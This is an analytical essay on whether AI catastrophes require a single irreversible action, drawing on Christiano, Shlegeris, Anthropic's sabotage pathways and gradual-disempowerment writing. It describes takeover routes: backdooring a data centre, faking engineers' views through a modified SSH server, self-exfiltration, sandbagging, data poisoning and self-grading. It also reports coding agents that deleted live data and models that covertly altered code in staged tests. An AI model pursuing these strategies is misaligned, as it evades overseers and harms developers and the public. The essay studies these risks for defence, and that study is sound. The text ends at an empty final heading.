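# Do realistic AI catastrophes require only a single irreversible action?

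## Where the question comes from

In writing on AI safety, a catastrophe usually means one of the worst outcomes that advanced AI could cause, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over important decisions. Researchers have described many routes to such an outcome. In some, an AI system takes a single irreversible action, while in others it has to take hundreds of actions over months, any of which might expose it. People who work on prevention disagree about which kind is more realistic, and the answer affects what they should build.

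Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, an AI agent is doing routine maintenance inside the company that made it. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run programs and send messages. One night it copies its own weights to a rented server in another country. The weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that make up the model. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Engineers see the transfer in the logs the next morning and cut the connection, but the copy remains on the rented server.

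In the second case, the agent helps with safety research and deliberately does the work a little badly. It leaves a bug in one experiment and steers a researcher away from a promising idea towards a dull one. No single act matters much, and a careful colleague could catch any of them. After eight months, the company trusts safeguards that don't work and gives its next model more freedom than it should.

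Preventing the first case requires stopping the copying before it finishes. A monitor that checks the logs a day later can do little more than help the company learn what went wrong. The same slow monitor is valuable in the second case, because the agent still has most of its work ahead of it when the first odd result appears. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, relies on this advantage in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), where it says that a handful of clearly detected sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw a model from important jobs, modify it heavily or watch it more closely. A company that mainly fears the first case will therefore prioritize barriers that act in advance, such as limits on outgoing data, while one that mainly fears the second will prioritize review. Barriers also slow down honest work, which is one reason to ask how realistic the first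 case is.

There is some evidence that agents will do this sort of thing. In simulations run by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models acting as agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. The researchers staged these scenarios, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but are very weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Engineers often divide an agent's work into episodes, each of which is one run at one task, from the first instruction to the last output. An episode can contain hundreds of actions, and a data centre may host thousands of episodes at the same time, all using the same model weights. "One act" could therefore mean one command, one episode, or something that many copies of a model do together.

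### Low stakes and high stakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the contrast more precise in 2021. He distinguished high-stakes settings, where a few of an AI's decisions can do serious harm, from low-stakes settings, where only its average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the model. He proposed starting with low-stakes settings because he was looking for a part of the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) that researchers could work on separately.

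A shop might use a model to draft replies to its customers. When the shop starts selling a new product, the model has never seen questions about it, and its replies are poor for a week. The developers collect the bad replies, mark them as bad and retrain the model on them, which fixes the problem. The shop has lost a week of good service.

This is an example of distributional shift, a standard worry about trained systems. In use, a model encounters situations unlike those in its training, and it may behave in ways nobody tested. When stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee those situations. They can train on the decisions that come up, and the mistakes made along the way do little harm in total. The argument even covers a model that tries to grab resources or interfere with its own training. By assumption, it can't make much progress quickly, so the developers have time to train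 the behaviour away before anything irreversible happens. Their main remaining difficulty is specifying what a good decision is.

Christiano also stated the condition formally. Suppose an AI makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the expected value of the whole outcome, assuming the AI behaves well afterward. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can update the model with what they learned from a decision. The goal is for the AI's total performance to fall short of a well-aligned model's by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. The product ρk is roughly the damage the AI can do before developers retrain it. Because of the square root, four times as many decisions only double the permitted shortfall, so the permitted loss per decision halves.

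The formula comes from imagining a run in which a well-aligned model makes every decision, then replacing those decisions with the actual model's one at a time. The total shortfall is the sum of the losses from each swap, and the theory of online learning puts a limit on such sums. The known limit holds for convex problems, in which going downhill always leads to the best solution, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expected something similar to hold anyway, on heuristic grounds. The argument also assumes that developers can measure the value of each decision exactly, which Christiano conceded they cannot do, since the value of some decisions becomes clear only years later.

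If a single decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as all the value at stake, and the formula is no longer useful because it only guarantees that losses won't exceed some multiple of that total. Delay in correcting an AI can be just as damaging. Twenty modest acts that an AI completes in one afternoon, before anyone can retrain it, may hurt the developers as badly as one large act. So a high-stakes setting requires that serious harm can be complete before correction arrives, but not strictly that a single decisive act causes it.

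Christiano did not expect the low-stakes assumption to hold in practice. It would hold only if no AI system in the world could quickly corrupt its training process or seize resources from people, and many of the dangers that worry researchers are abrupt moves of this kind. He made the assumption so that he could solve the easier part first and handle catastrophes separately.

Low stakes do not make a setting safe, either. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous harm there if people could not understand the pieces, because retraining corrects a model only if somebody can tell that its decisions were bad. The second invented case has the same problem on a smaller scale.

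### The problem left over after oversight

Scalable oversight methods aim to tell good decisions from bad ones. They use AI to help people judge the work of AI systems when people could not judge it unaided. For example, one model might search another model's code for faults and point a human reviewer to the suspicious lines.

If these methods work, developers can correctly grade any sample of an AI's output and train the AI towards better grades. Over time, this training reduces ordinary defects such as poor research and careless code. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "catastrophic" as a technical term for the actions this process does not fix, which are unacceptably bad even when they happen very rarely and the AI behaves well otherwise.

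Oversight that works well on average can still miss such actions. Suppose an agent submits a million code changes, of which 999,999 are excellent and one, to use Shlegeris's example, gives the agent control of the data centre it runs in. Its average grade is close to perfect, and a reviewer who samples one change in a thousand will probably never see the bad one. If the developers find it afterwards, they may no longer control the computers they would use to retrain the model. Shlegeris therefore adds an assumption to the high-stakes problem, which is that developers have a checker that can tell whether a proposed action is catastrophic, but it takes a lot of resources to run. Because they can't run it on every action, they need another way to stop the AI from taking the rare action that the checker would have rejected.

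This usage differs from the everyday one. Planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer system, could be a catastrophic action even if the backdoor hurt nobody for months. A thousand slightly bad research recommendations might ruin a safety programme, and perhaps cause a catastrophe, without any of them being a catastrophic action.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

To see which of these descriptions fits the dangers that developers plan for, we can check them against Anthropic's list. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) drew it up for Claude Opus 4 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic revised it in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and kept eight pathways on the list in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2".

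Each pathway is an intermediate state that makes a later catastrophe more likely, rather than one that causes mass deaths directly. In February, Anthropic gave raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more as an example of the size of increase it had in mind. The table uses the August names and the February ratings. Frequency is how often the model would have to misbehave, and complexity is how difficult its hardest act would be. A "misaligned" model is one whose behaviour or aims conflict with what its developers intended.

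| Pathway | What the AI would do | Frequency | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad or diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Repeatedly do worse work than it could | High | Low |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Tamper with a few well-chosen experiments or systems | Low | High |
| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Leave security holes for its successors to find | Low | High |
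| Poisoning the training data of future models | Plant examples that change a successor's aims | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Copy weights to an outside server and keep a model running there | Low | High |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Run an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's own systems | Moderate | High |
| Undermining research at other large AI developers | Do similar things inside another company | Varied | Varied |
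| Undermining decisions within major governments | Slant the information that reaches officials | High | Moderate |

No row combines low frequency with low complexity. Anthropic thinks the model would have to repeat easy acts constantly, and that a few acts would be enough only if they were difficult. If that is right, one easy act is not enough in any of the eight rows. But "low frequency" need not mean a single act, and these are a company's judgments about its own model. Tasks that were hard for Opus 4.6 may also be routine for a later system.

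The 2025 list contained an exception, a ninth pathway in which the model leaks its developer's confidential information onto the open internet. Anthropic (2025) rated this pathway low on both counts, and a model could complete it within one episode. The company considered it the hardest pathway to rule out and the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. More generally, Anthropic found its evidence strongly reassuring about plans that need long and reliable execution, and less reassuring about one-off actions. The leak pathway does not appear in the 2026 lists.

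The argument now also covers time to react. In February Anthropic estimated that most pathways would take at least a few days to become irreversible. In August it argued separately about reversible and irreversible threats, and it was less confident overall. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The August edition puts all eight pathways under "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which is easy to confuse with Christiano's term. One of those pathways, diffuse sandbagging, works through many decisions that hardly matter individually, so by Christiano's definition it could happen in a low-stakes setting.

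In February, Anthropic held that these pathways, together with others that the same safeguards would address, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the list useful but rejects the inference from listed dangers to unlisted ones. A developer's success against eight dangers it prepared for is weak evidence about a ninth that it did not expect. Mowshowitz also objects that the August threat model centres on intentional harm, when much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was incidental. That seems a fair criticism of the list as a guarantee, but less so of the list as an inventory, since a danger can be worth studying without being the only one.

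The August analysis has received limited outside scrutiny. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, is a fairly lightweight assessment based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. The eight pathways leave out people who use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic assesses that danger separately because it involves AI helping a human attacker who already intends harm.

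## What counts as one step, and what counts as irreversible

Anthropic's frequency ratings depend on what counts as one act. Suppose an agent writes a script that makes 500 changes to a company's servers, then runs it. This can be counted as 500 changes, two commands (one to save the script and one to run it) or one episode. If forty copies of the model do the same thing on the same night under one plan, their actions can also be counted together as one campaign. All of these counts are valid, but the company can't use any of them to measure how exposed it was. An agent that wanted to keep its number of commands low could write a longer script.

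A more useful number is how many stopping points there were, meaning separate moments when a defender could have noticed the attack and stopped it. A moment qualifies only if some person or automatic check could have detected the problem while there was still time to act effectively. If the script runs in two seconds with nobody watching, there are no stopping points between its first change and its last, and the company's only chance to stop it came before it started. If the servers accept 100 changes at a time and an engineer has to approve each batch, there are five stopping points, however the script is written.

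The number of steps depends on both the attack and the defence, so we can't say how many steps it takes to steal a model without knowing whose computers it is on. Checks count separately only if they are independent. If two reviewers rely on the same false summary written by the agent, the company has only one chance to stop it.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who talk about a "single irreversible action" may mean that the act is sufficient, so the AI needs to do nothing more, or that nobody can undo it in the time available. They often also assume that nobody could have seen it coming. Most real cases have some of these properties but not all.

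Christiano's formula for low-stakes settings contains a good test of sufficiency, because it values each decision on the assumption that the AI behaves well afterward. An act is sufficient if the catastrophe would still happen even if the AI became perfectly honest one second later. The test needs care when a harm has many preconditions. If a plan needs a hundred harmless-looking preparations, the test attributes none of the harm to the first 99 and all of it to whichever comes last, even if that one was the easiest.

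| Case | Is it sufficient? | Can anyone undo it in time? | Was there warning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launching a ballistic missile | Yes | No, short of shooting it down | Usually |
| Deleting a database that has a separate backup | Yes | Yes | Varies |
| Deleting a database and every backup | Yes | No | Varies |
| Planting a security flaw that lies unused for months | No | Yes, if somebody finds it | Rarely |
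| Draining The DAO, an investment fund, in 2016 | No | Yes, with great difficulty | Yes |

Once launched, a ballistic missile requires no further action from the people who launched it, and they cannot call it back. But a launch is foreseeable, and governments have spent decades guarding launch systems with this act in mind, so almost all of the defence happens before a launch.

Whether a deletion is irreversible depends on what other copies exist. In April 2026, an AI coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, a startup that hosted its data with a company called Railway. The agent hit a credential mismatch and guessed that deleting a storage volume would affect only a test copy. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that one command deleted the live database and the volume's backups in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. When asked about it later,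 the agent described deleting a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the surrounding systems, since Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data.

Railway at first indicated that it could not recover any of the data. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway restored it within days, apparently in full. The agent was wrong to think the deletion was irreversible, and nearly everyone else made the same mistake for a while. Crane had to start rebuilding the company's records by hand without knowing whether there was a backup.

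Whether a loss is reversible also depends on how much time there is to repair it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another incident, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season and months of work. If the raw footage survives, editors could cut the season again given a year, but they can't do it in a few weeks, so the loss is irreversible for a broadcaster with a release date.

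Unlike a missile launch, a planted security flaw does no damage until somebody uses it, and an engineer who finds it can often repair it in an afternoon. It is dangerous because nobody knows to look for it. An honest AI could even introduce one by accident, and it would do no harm if no attacker found it.

### The theft that Ethereum's users reversed

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly maintain one ledger of who owns its currency, ether. The fund held nearly $200 million. The computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer compares a flaw in its code to a cash machine that hands over money before deducting it from the account. In June 2016 a thief exploited this flaw. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the thief's program called the withdrawal function again before the first call had finished,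 and so collected the same payment many times within one transaction. The number of steps in the theft therefore differs greatly depending on whether we count transactions or payments.

The thief took roughly $60 million despite earlier warnings. In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, Sirer (2026) recalls that a colleague had described this class of flaw in August 2014. Three weeks before the theft, Sirer and two others publicly called for people to stop using the fund.

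The theft was not sufficient, either. The stolen ether went into a "child DAO", an offshoot of the fund, and the fund's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing it for about 27 days, even if nobody intervened. These rules turned out to be the fund's best protection, but they were also what had first alarmed Sirer, because honest members had to create a child DAO and wait in the same way to get their money out.

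That left the question of how to undo a transaction on a system whose selling point was that transactions could not be undone. Fortune (2016) describes how a group of friendly hackers tried to steal the money back and recovered part of it. Recovering the rest required a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's software that moved the money despite the ledger's ordinary rules. In *To fork or not to fork* (2016), on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Jeffrey Wilcke explained that no single body, including the foundation, could make that decision. The people who ran the network's computers had to adopt the new software.

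Most of them did. On July 20, 33 days after the theft, the new software took about 12 million ether from contracts holding the stolen and rescued money and put it where members could reclaim it. Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reports that about 85% of miners, whose computers add new entries to the ledger, were working on the changed version. A minority kept using the old ledger, where the theft was never reversed. Buterin's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) explains that anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both ledgers. Sirer puts the old version's market value at far less than 1% of Ethereum's, so the reversal was incomplete but good enough for nearly everyone.

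The case shows that "irreversible" often means irreversible under the rules of some system. People who can act outside those rules may still have a remedy. Here they had one because they still controlled the computers that kept the ledger and could agree on what to do with them. They would have had no remedy if the thief had also taken over most of those computers.

### The decisive step

An attack usually involves preparation before the act that matters most and harm after it. The decisive step is the act after which defenders can no longer prevent the catastrophe, whether or not any harm has occurred yet. The point of no return is the moment when that step takes effect.

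Suppose an AI locks the operators of a water plant out of their controls on Monday and then spends a week ruining the pumps one at a time. On Monday evening every tap in the city still works, and the AI has hundreds of commands left to send. The lockout was still the decisive step if the operators have no other way in. But if an engineer can walk in and cut the power, the point of no return comes later or not at all.

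So a decisive step need not be sufficient. The claim that a catastrophe requires only a single irreversible action could therefore mean that the AI has to do only one thing, or that one of the many things it has to do ends the defenders' chances of stopping it. The second reading is much easier to satisfy. It also implies that defenders should count only the stopping points before the decisive step, because later ones can't prevent the catastrophe. If the third act in an attack of a thousand acts is decisive, defenders may have only two chances to prevent it.

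The correction window is the time between an act and the moment when nobody can undo or contain it any longer. Within it, defenders have to notice the act, decide what to do, and do it. The theft from The DAO was noticed quickly, and Buterin posted the warning while the thief was still draining the fund, but people spent much of the following month arguing about what to do. The window for an intercontinental missile is about half an hour, and only defenders with an interceptor can use it.

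Defenders can sometimes lengthen the correction window with little effort. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended a policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. If an agent sent the same mistaken command under that policy, its customer would have two days to object. But a longer window doesn't help defenders who don't know that anything is wrong. The planted flaw may be correctable for months without their knowing it exists. By the time somebody uses it, they may have only seconds left to respond.

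### One zero in a product

The theory of online learning offers a more exact way to describe irreparable harm. An online learner makes a long series of decisions and improves as it goes, and researchers usually judge it by the sum of its payoffs. An early mistake costs something, but enough good decisions make up for it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a product instead. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm, including a car crash. If μ₁ is the payoff at the first step and there are T steps, the probability of getting through all of them is

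μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The steps do not have to be independent, because each payoff is already conditional on having survived the earlier ones. Three invented agents, each taking three steps, show how the product differs from the sum:

| Agent | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairly careful throughout | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.729 |
| Perfect, then ruinous | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
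| Careless throughout | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.294 |

The ruinous agent and the careless agent have the same sum, but the careless one avoids catastrophe about 29% of the time and the ruinous one never does. If the ruinous agent takes a fourth step perfectly, its sum rises to 3.0 but its product remains zero.

Christiano's low-stakes formula, by contrast, adds losses together. A learner that satisfies it might make 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, which is fine for answering customers' emails. But if any of those mistakes could be irreparable, the total matters, and it has grown tenfold. Plaut and colleagues set a stricter goal. They give the learner a mentor, a supervisor it can ask what to do, and they want the gap between the learner's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe to shrink to zero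 over the whole run.

The product gives reason to worry about many small risks as well as single acts. One zero makes the whole product zero, but a thousand steps that are each 99.9% safe also leave only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

The paper's main negative result depends on small risks. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when its mentor would certainly avoid one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section tells the learner nothing about the others, so it has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, a few hundred questions and the highest risks the proof uses, no wrong guess has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, yet the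 learner's chance of surviving all million steps is below 1 in 100,000. When the catastrophe happens, it follows from one guess, but that guess was no worse than thousands of others.

Plaut and colleagues avoid this result by making two assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough for standard online learning methods to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Their algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method and asks for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. Under these assumptions, both the extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall towards zero.

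*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to learners that also have to do useful work, in worlds where there is no way back from some situations. In its example, a learner faces two untried actions, one leading to "Heaven", a high payoff forever, and the other to "Hell", a low payoff forever. If the learner can find out which is which only by trying, it has no safe way to choose. Some common scoring methods would even pass a learner that chose Hell, because they compare it only with what it could still achieve from there.

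These theorems are about a learner that asks for help when it is unsure. An AI that intended harm would presumably not ask, so the theorems put no limit on what it could do. The model's definition of irreparable harm still applies to such an AI, because later good behaviour cannot cancel the loss.

### Catastrophes with no decisive step

The philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) takes this as the conventional view and calls it the decisive hypothesis, in which AI threatens humanity through abrupt, large-scale events. Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

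Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals can exploit household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

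The cyberattack triggers the catastrophe in this story, but it is far from sufficient to cause one, so it isn't the single irreversible action. A country with solvent banks and news that people believed might have recovered from the same blackout after a terrible month. The catastrophe depended mostly on earlier damage, and no earlier act stands out as the one that ended the defenders' chances.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 demonstrated. Interconnection does seem to make trouble spread faster, but the pandemic is a poor example of permanent collapse, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. The accumulative hypothesis explains how societies become fragile more convincingly than it explains why they could never recover.

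Neither Christiano's world that deteriorates "in a thousand tiny pieces" nor the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) has a trigger. *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that institutions serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour. Governments depend on workers' taxes, and even dictators depend on soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, these dependencies weaken one by one. Nobody has to plan this, and every AI system involved may be doing exactly what its user asked.

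Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem and try to stop it, each remedy tends to move it somewhere else. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs. Those people can live on the income, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from automation will also use their money to influence the state. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible even if no group of AIs seizes power.

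*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic means to restore it. By this definition, people who have handed over a great deal of authority but could still take it back have not yet suffered the catastrophe. The same distinction mattered for The DAO, where the money had been taken but could still be recovered.

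A process like this may still offer few chances to stop it, even though it consists of millions of visible acts spread over years. For example, a hospital might sensibly let an AI read its X-rays because the AI makes fewer mistakes. It would then be sensible to train fewer radiologists. Fifteen years later, the hospital might want people to check the AI's work and find that hardly anyone knows how. The first decision was easy to reverse early on, but nobody had a reason to reverse it until too few people had the skills to take over.

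*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues more generally that each time institutions bypass human judgment, they become less able to exercise it, until people lack the expertise and standing to contest what AI systems decide. Later steps therefore offer fewer real chances to object than earlier ones, even if they look the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in armed forces may shrink so subtly that nobody detects it before people have given up their authority.

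A stopping point also requires someone able to stop the process. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity as a whole has no defined central authority, and that it can lose control through local, often rational decisions to delegate. Ethereum's users had no central authority either, yet they acted within five weeks, but they were responding to a single theft of a known amount on a known day. Many separate, reasonable decisions give people no comparable event to rally against. An AI that sabotaged research through many small acts would deliberately exploit a similar weakness.

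Jedlička (2026) raises a serious objection to these gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course, and they may do so merely because they expect trouble. Jedlička therefore expects the path to branch, and thinks major social conflict could arrive before the most advanced AI does.

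This is a good reason to distrust any forecast in which nobody fights back, though it is less clear that fighting back would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push aside those who resist. Still, a strike or an election fought over automation would lead many people to notice the same thing at once and give them a chance to demand a change, which a smooth decline would not. Such resistance would have a better chance early on, while governments still need their citizens' taxes and employers still need human labour.

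## The argument that one small act can end human control

People can resist an AI system only if they know something is wrong. In 2022 Shlegeris described how an AI could keep them from knowing this early on, by doing something a skilled human hacker could already do.

The AI in his story is useful, but it still depends on people and would lose an open fight with them. It writes some of the code for the data centre where it runs. One of its changes contains a backdoor that gives it root access, meaning unrestricted control, to every computer in the building. It then alters the SSH server, the program that engineers use to log in to those computers from elsewhere. From then on, the AI can intercept whatever the engineers type and whatever they see in reply. (Shlegeris credits this detail to the researcher Carl Shulman.)

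Nothing visible happens for about a month. The engineers keep training and improving AI systems, unaware that some of what they see is fake, and their work makes the AI stronger. Once it is strong enough to stop hiding, it secures its data centres by force and builds factories. Shlegeris thinks that if people die in this story, they probably die at this point.

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers will let an AI change the software of its own data centre before the AI could defeat humanity.
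2. Hiding a backdoor there is much easier than defeating humanity.
3. Once the AI controls the computers, people see only what it lets them see.
4. People who see nothing wrong will keep making the AI more powerful.
5. In time, the AI will become powerful enough to win openly.

The first premise was speculative in 2022, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. The second is plausible because people already plant backdoors. A defender has to find every backdoor, because an attacker needs only one to work. A second AI that reviews the code may correctly flag it as probably containing a backdoor but fail to locate it. Developers could refuse to run code written by AI, but their data centre would then be less efficient and might be easier for outsiders with AI tools to break into.

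The third premise matters most. When hackers gain root access to a company's computers, the company can recover if somebody notices, disconnects the machines and reinstalls their software. The AI in Shlegeris's scenario prevents anyone from noticing. It also gains control of its own training, so it can give itself good grades for bad behaviour. Any monitoring AI that runs in the same data centre can no longer interfere. Safeguards that may have looked independent fail together because they all relied on the same computers.

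The deception has to be nearly complete, though. Suppose the developer's internet provider separately records how much data leaves the building, and an engineer compares that record with the company's dashboard every Friday. If the AI sends data out and fakes only the dashboard, the engineer will find the discrepancy within a week, and the staff can still cut the power. So the backdoor is decisive only if nobody has an accurate source of information about the data centre, or nobody checks it. Developers can arrange both the source and the checks in advance.

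The backdoor alone is not enough for a catastrophe, because the AI still has to keep up the deception for a month and then win a physical conflict, which might take many thousands of acts. But that single step can leave people unaware of their situation. They still have chances to stop the AI, but they don't know they need to use them.

### Taking control and creating power

Shlegeris calls the backdoor a zero-sum action because, like stealing a computer, it only transfers control of things that already exist. Building a computer is positive-sum because it adds something of value to the world. He contrasts his story with one in which an AI works out how to make molecule-sized machines and pays a stranger on the internet to mix the ingredients. That AI has to solve a scientific problem that no one else has been able to solve, while the AI in the data centre only has to get a bad piece of code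 past its reviewers.

If seizing control is easier than inventing a new technology, AI systems will be able to do it earlier, while they are still doing routine work and few people are afraid of them.

One commenter objected that an AI might simply buy computing power. Shlegeris replied that it depends on whose money the AI spends. If it uses its developer's funds to rent servers elsewhere, it is taking resources from its developer. If it invents something worth ten trillion dollars, sells it and buys computers with the proceeds, it is spending wealth it created. He expects that AIs will be able to misuse their developers' money before they can make inventions like that.

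That seems right, but some cases fall in between. An agent that earned a few thousand dollars a month from honest programming could rent a server without robbing anyone, and its developer would have just as little oversight as if the agent had stolen the money. The loss of oversight therefore seems more important than the theft.

### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the data-centre story was too narrow. An AI might instead hack some unrelated server, persuade a stranger to buy it computing power, talk a researcher into giving it a larger share of the existing machines, or threaten somebody who could help it. Shlegeris accepted almost all of these as examples of his point that the AI takes somebody else's resources in a way that stops people from observing it or interfering. He later wished he had said that, in the typical catastrophe, the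 AI either escapes from the data centre or gets root access to it. A year after making the argument, he thought the two were about equally likely.

Habryka also doubted that the AI would need to break in. He thought the most likely outcome was that the most reckless developer would give its AI something close to root access and put it in charge of its own training. As long as the AI didn't openly signal hostility, people would keep giving it more resources. A monitor might then have no hostile act to catch until the takeover itself. The decisive step would be the managers' decision to grant access, probably for ordinary business reasons. Shlegeris's argument doesn't rule out this scenario, which suggests that a secret backdoor is mainly a problem for companies careful enough to withhold access.

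Habryka's remaining objection was that even if developers prevent every backdoor and escape, AI systems will keep getting smarter, and one may eventually be able to kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon or some new technology. He expected most possible futures to end in disaster at the backdoor stage or earlier, and most of the rest to end badly too. Treating the easier problem as the typical one therefore seemed wrong to him.

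Shlegeris replied that he was using "catastrophic" in his technical sense, which assumes that scalable oversight already works. On that assumption, an AI that can take an enormously powerful single action is easier to supervise than one that has to take many small ones.

### Why not ask for one good action?

*Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" once covered disasters too, but by late 2021 researchers used it for good events that guarantee a win for humanity or make one much more likely.

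The usual example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thinks that superhuman AI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. He imagines an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, so that nobody can build a dangerous AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. In another example, from Arbital, an AI copies the brains of fifty researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so they could do a century of work on alignment in less than four days. They might still fail, but they would have a far better chance of succeeding.

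Very few achievements meet this standard. Arbital excludes making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. It even excludes curing cancer, because that would leave the alignment problem unsolved.

Suppose each use of the expensive checker in Shlegeris's high-stakes problem costs $10,000. Checking a million code changes would cost $10 billion, while checking three actions would cost $30,000. If an AI is powerful enough to take over the world in one action, why not ask it for three pivotal acts that would save the world, check those, and let it do nothing else?

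Shlegeris answers that he is assuming people's position is precarious enough for them to "lose a lot of control due to a few small but crucial changes", not that the AI is that powerful. No three actions by this AI would save the world. To get much benefit from it, the developer needs it to do a million ordinary things, and any of them could contain the backdoor.

This answer depends on taking control being easier than saving the world. If AI systems became capable of both at the same time, developers could ask for a few world-saving actions and skip the million ordinary ones. Shlegeris expects taking control to become possible much earlier, so he thinks there will be a dangerous period in which AI can end human control with one action but can't yet save the world with a few.

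For later, more powerful systems, his reply also depends on the checker's ability to judge a plan. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people could not check a plan strong enough to save the world, because it would rely on facts they don't know. Somebody in the thirteenth century who saw the complete design of an air conditioner still wouldn't understand why the air came out cold. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, since in virtually every field checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

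In an example from Arbital, an AI is confined so tightly that it can only produce formal proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A simple program verifies each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. People could use this AI without trusting it, but no one has found a theorem whose provability would save the world. Christiano's rule works well for proofs and for machines that engineers can test on a small scale. It is less convincing for actions that affect the whole world at once, as most proposed pivotal acts would.

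Christiano thinks the search for one such act is misguided. Well-aligned AI could reduce the danger without any single pivotal contribution, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit. A company with the power to shut down everyone else's chips could also dictate terms to governments, which would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* similarly argues for many acts by many people and institutions, which would be harder to coordinate but might involve less extreme risks. If these arguments are right, making the world safe will probably take a long series of acts, even if one act is enough to end human control.

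### One action and one chance

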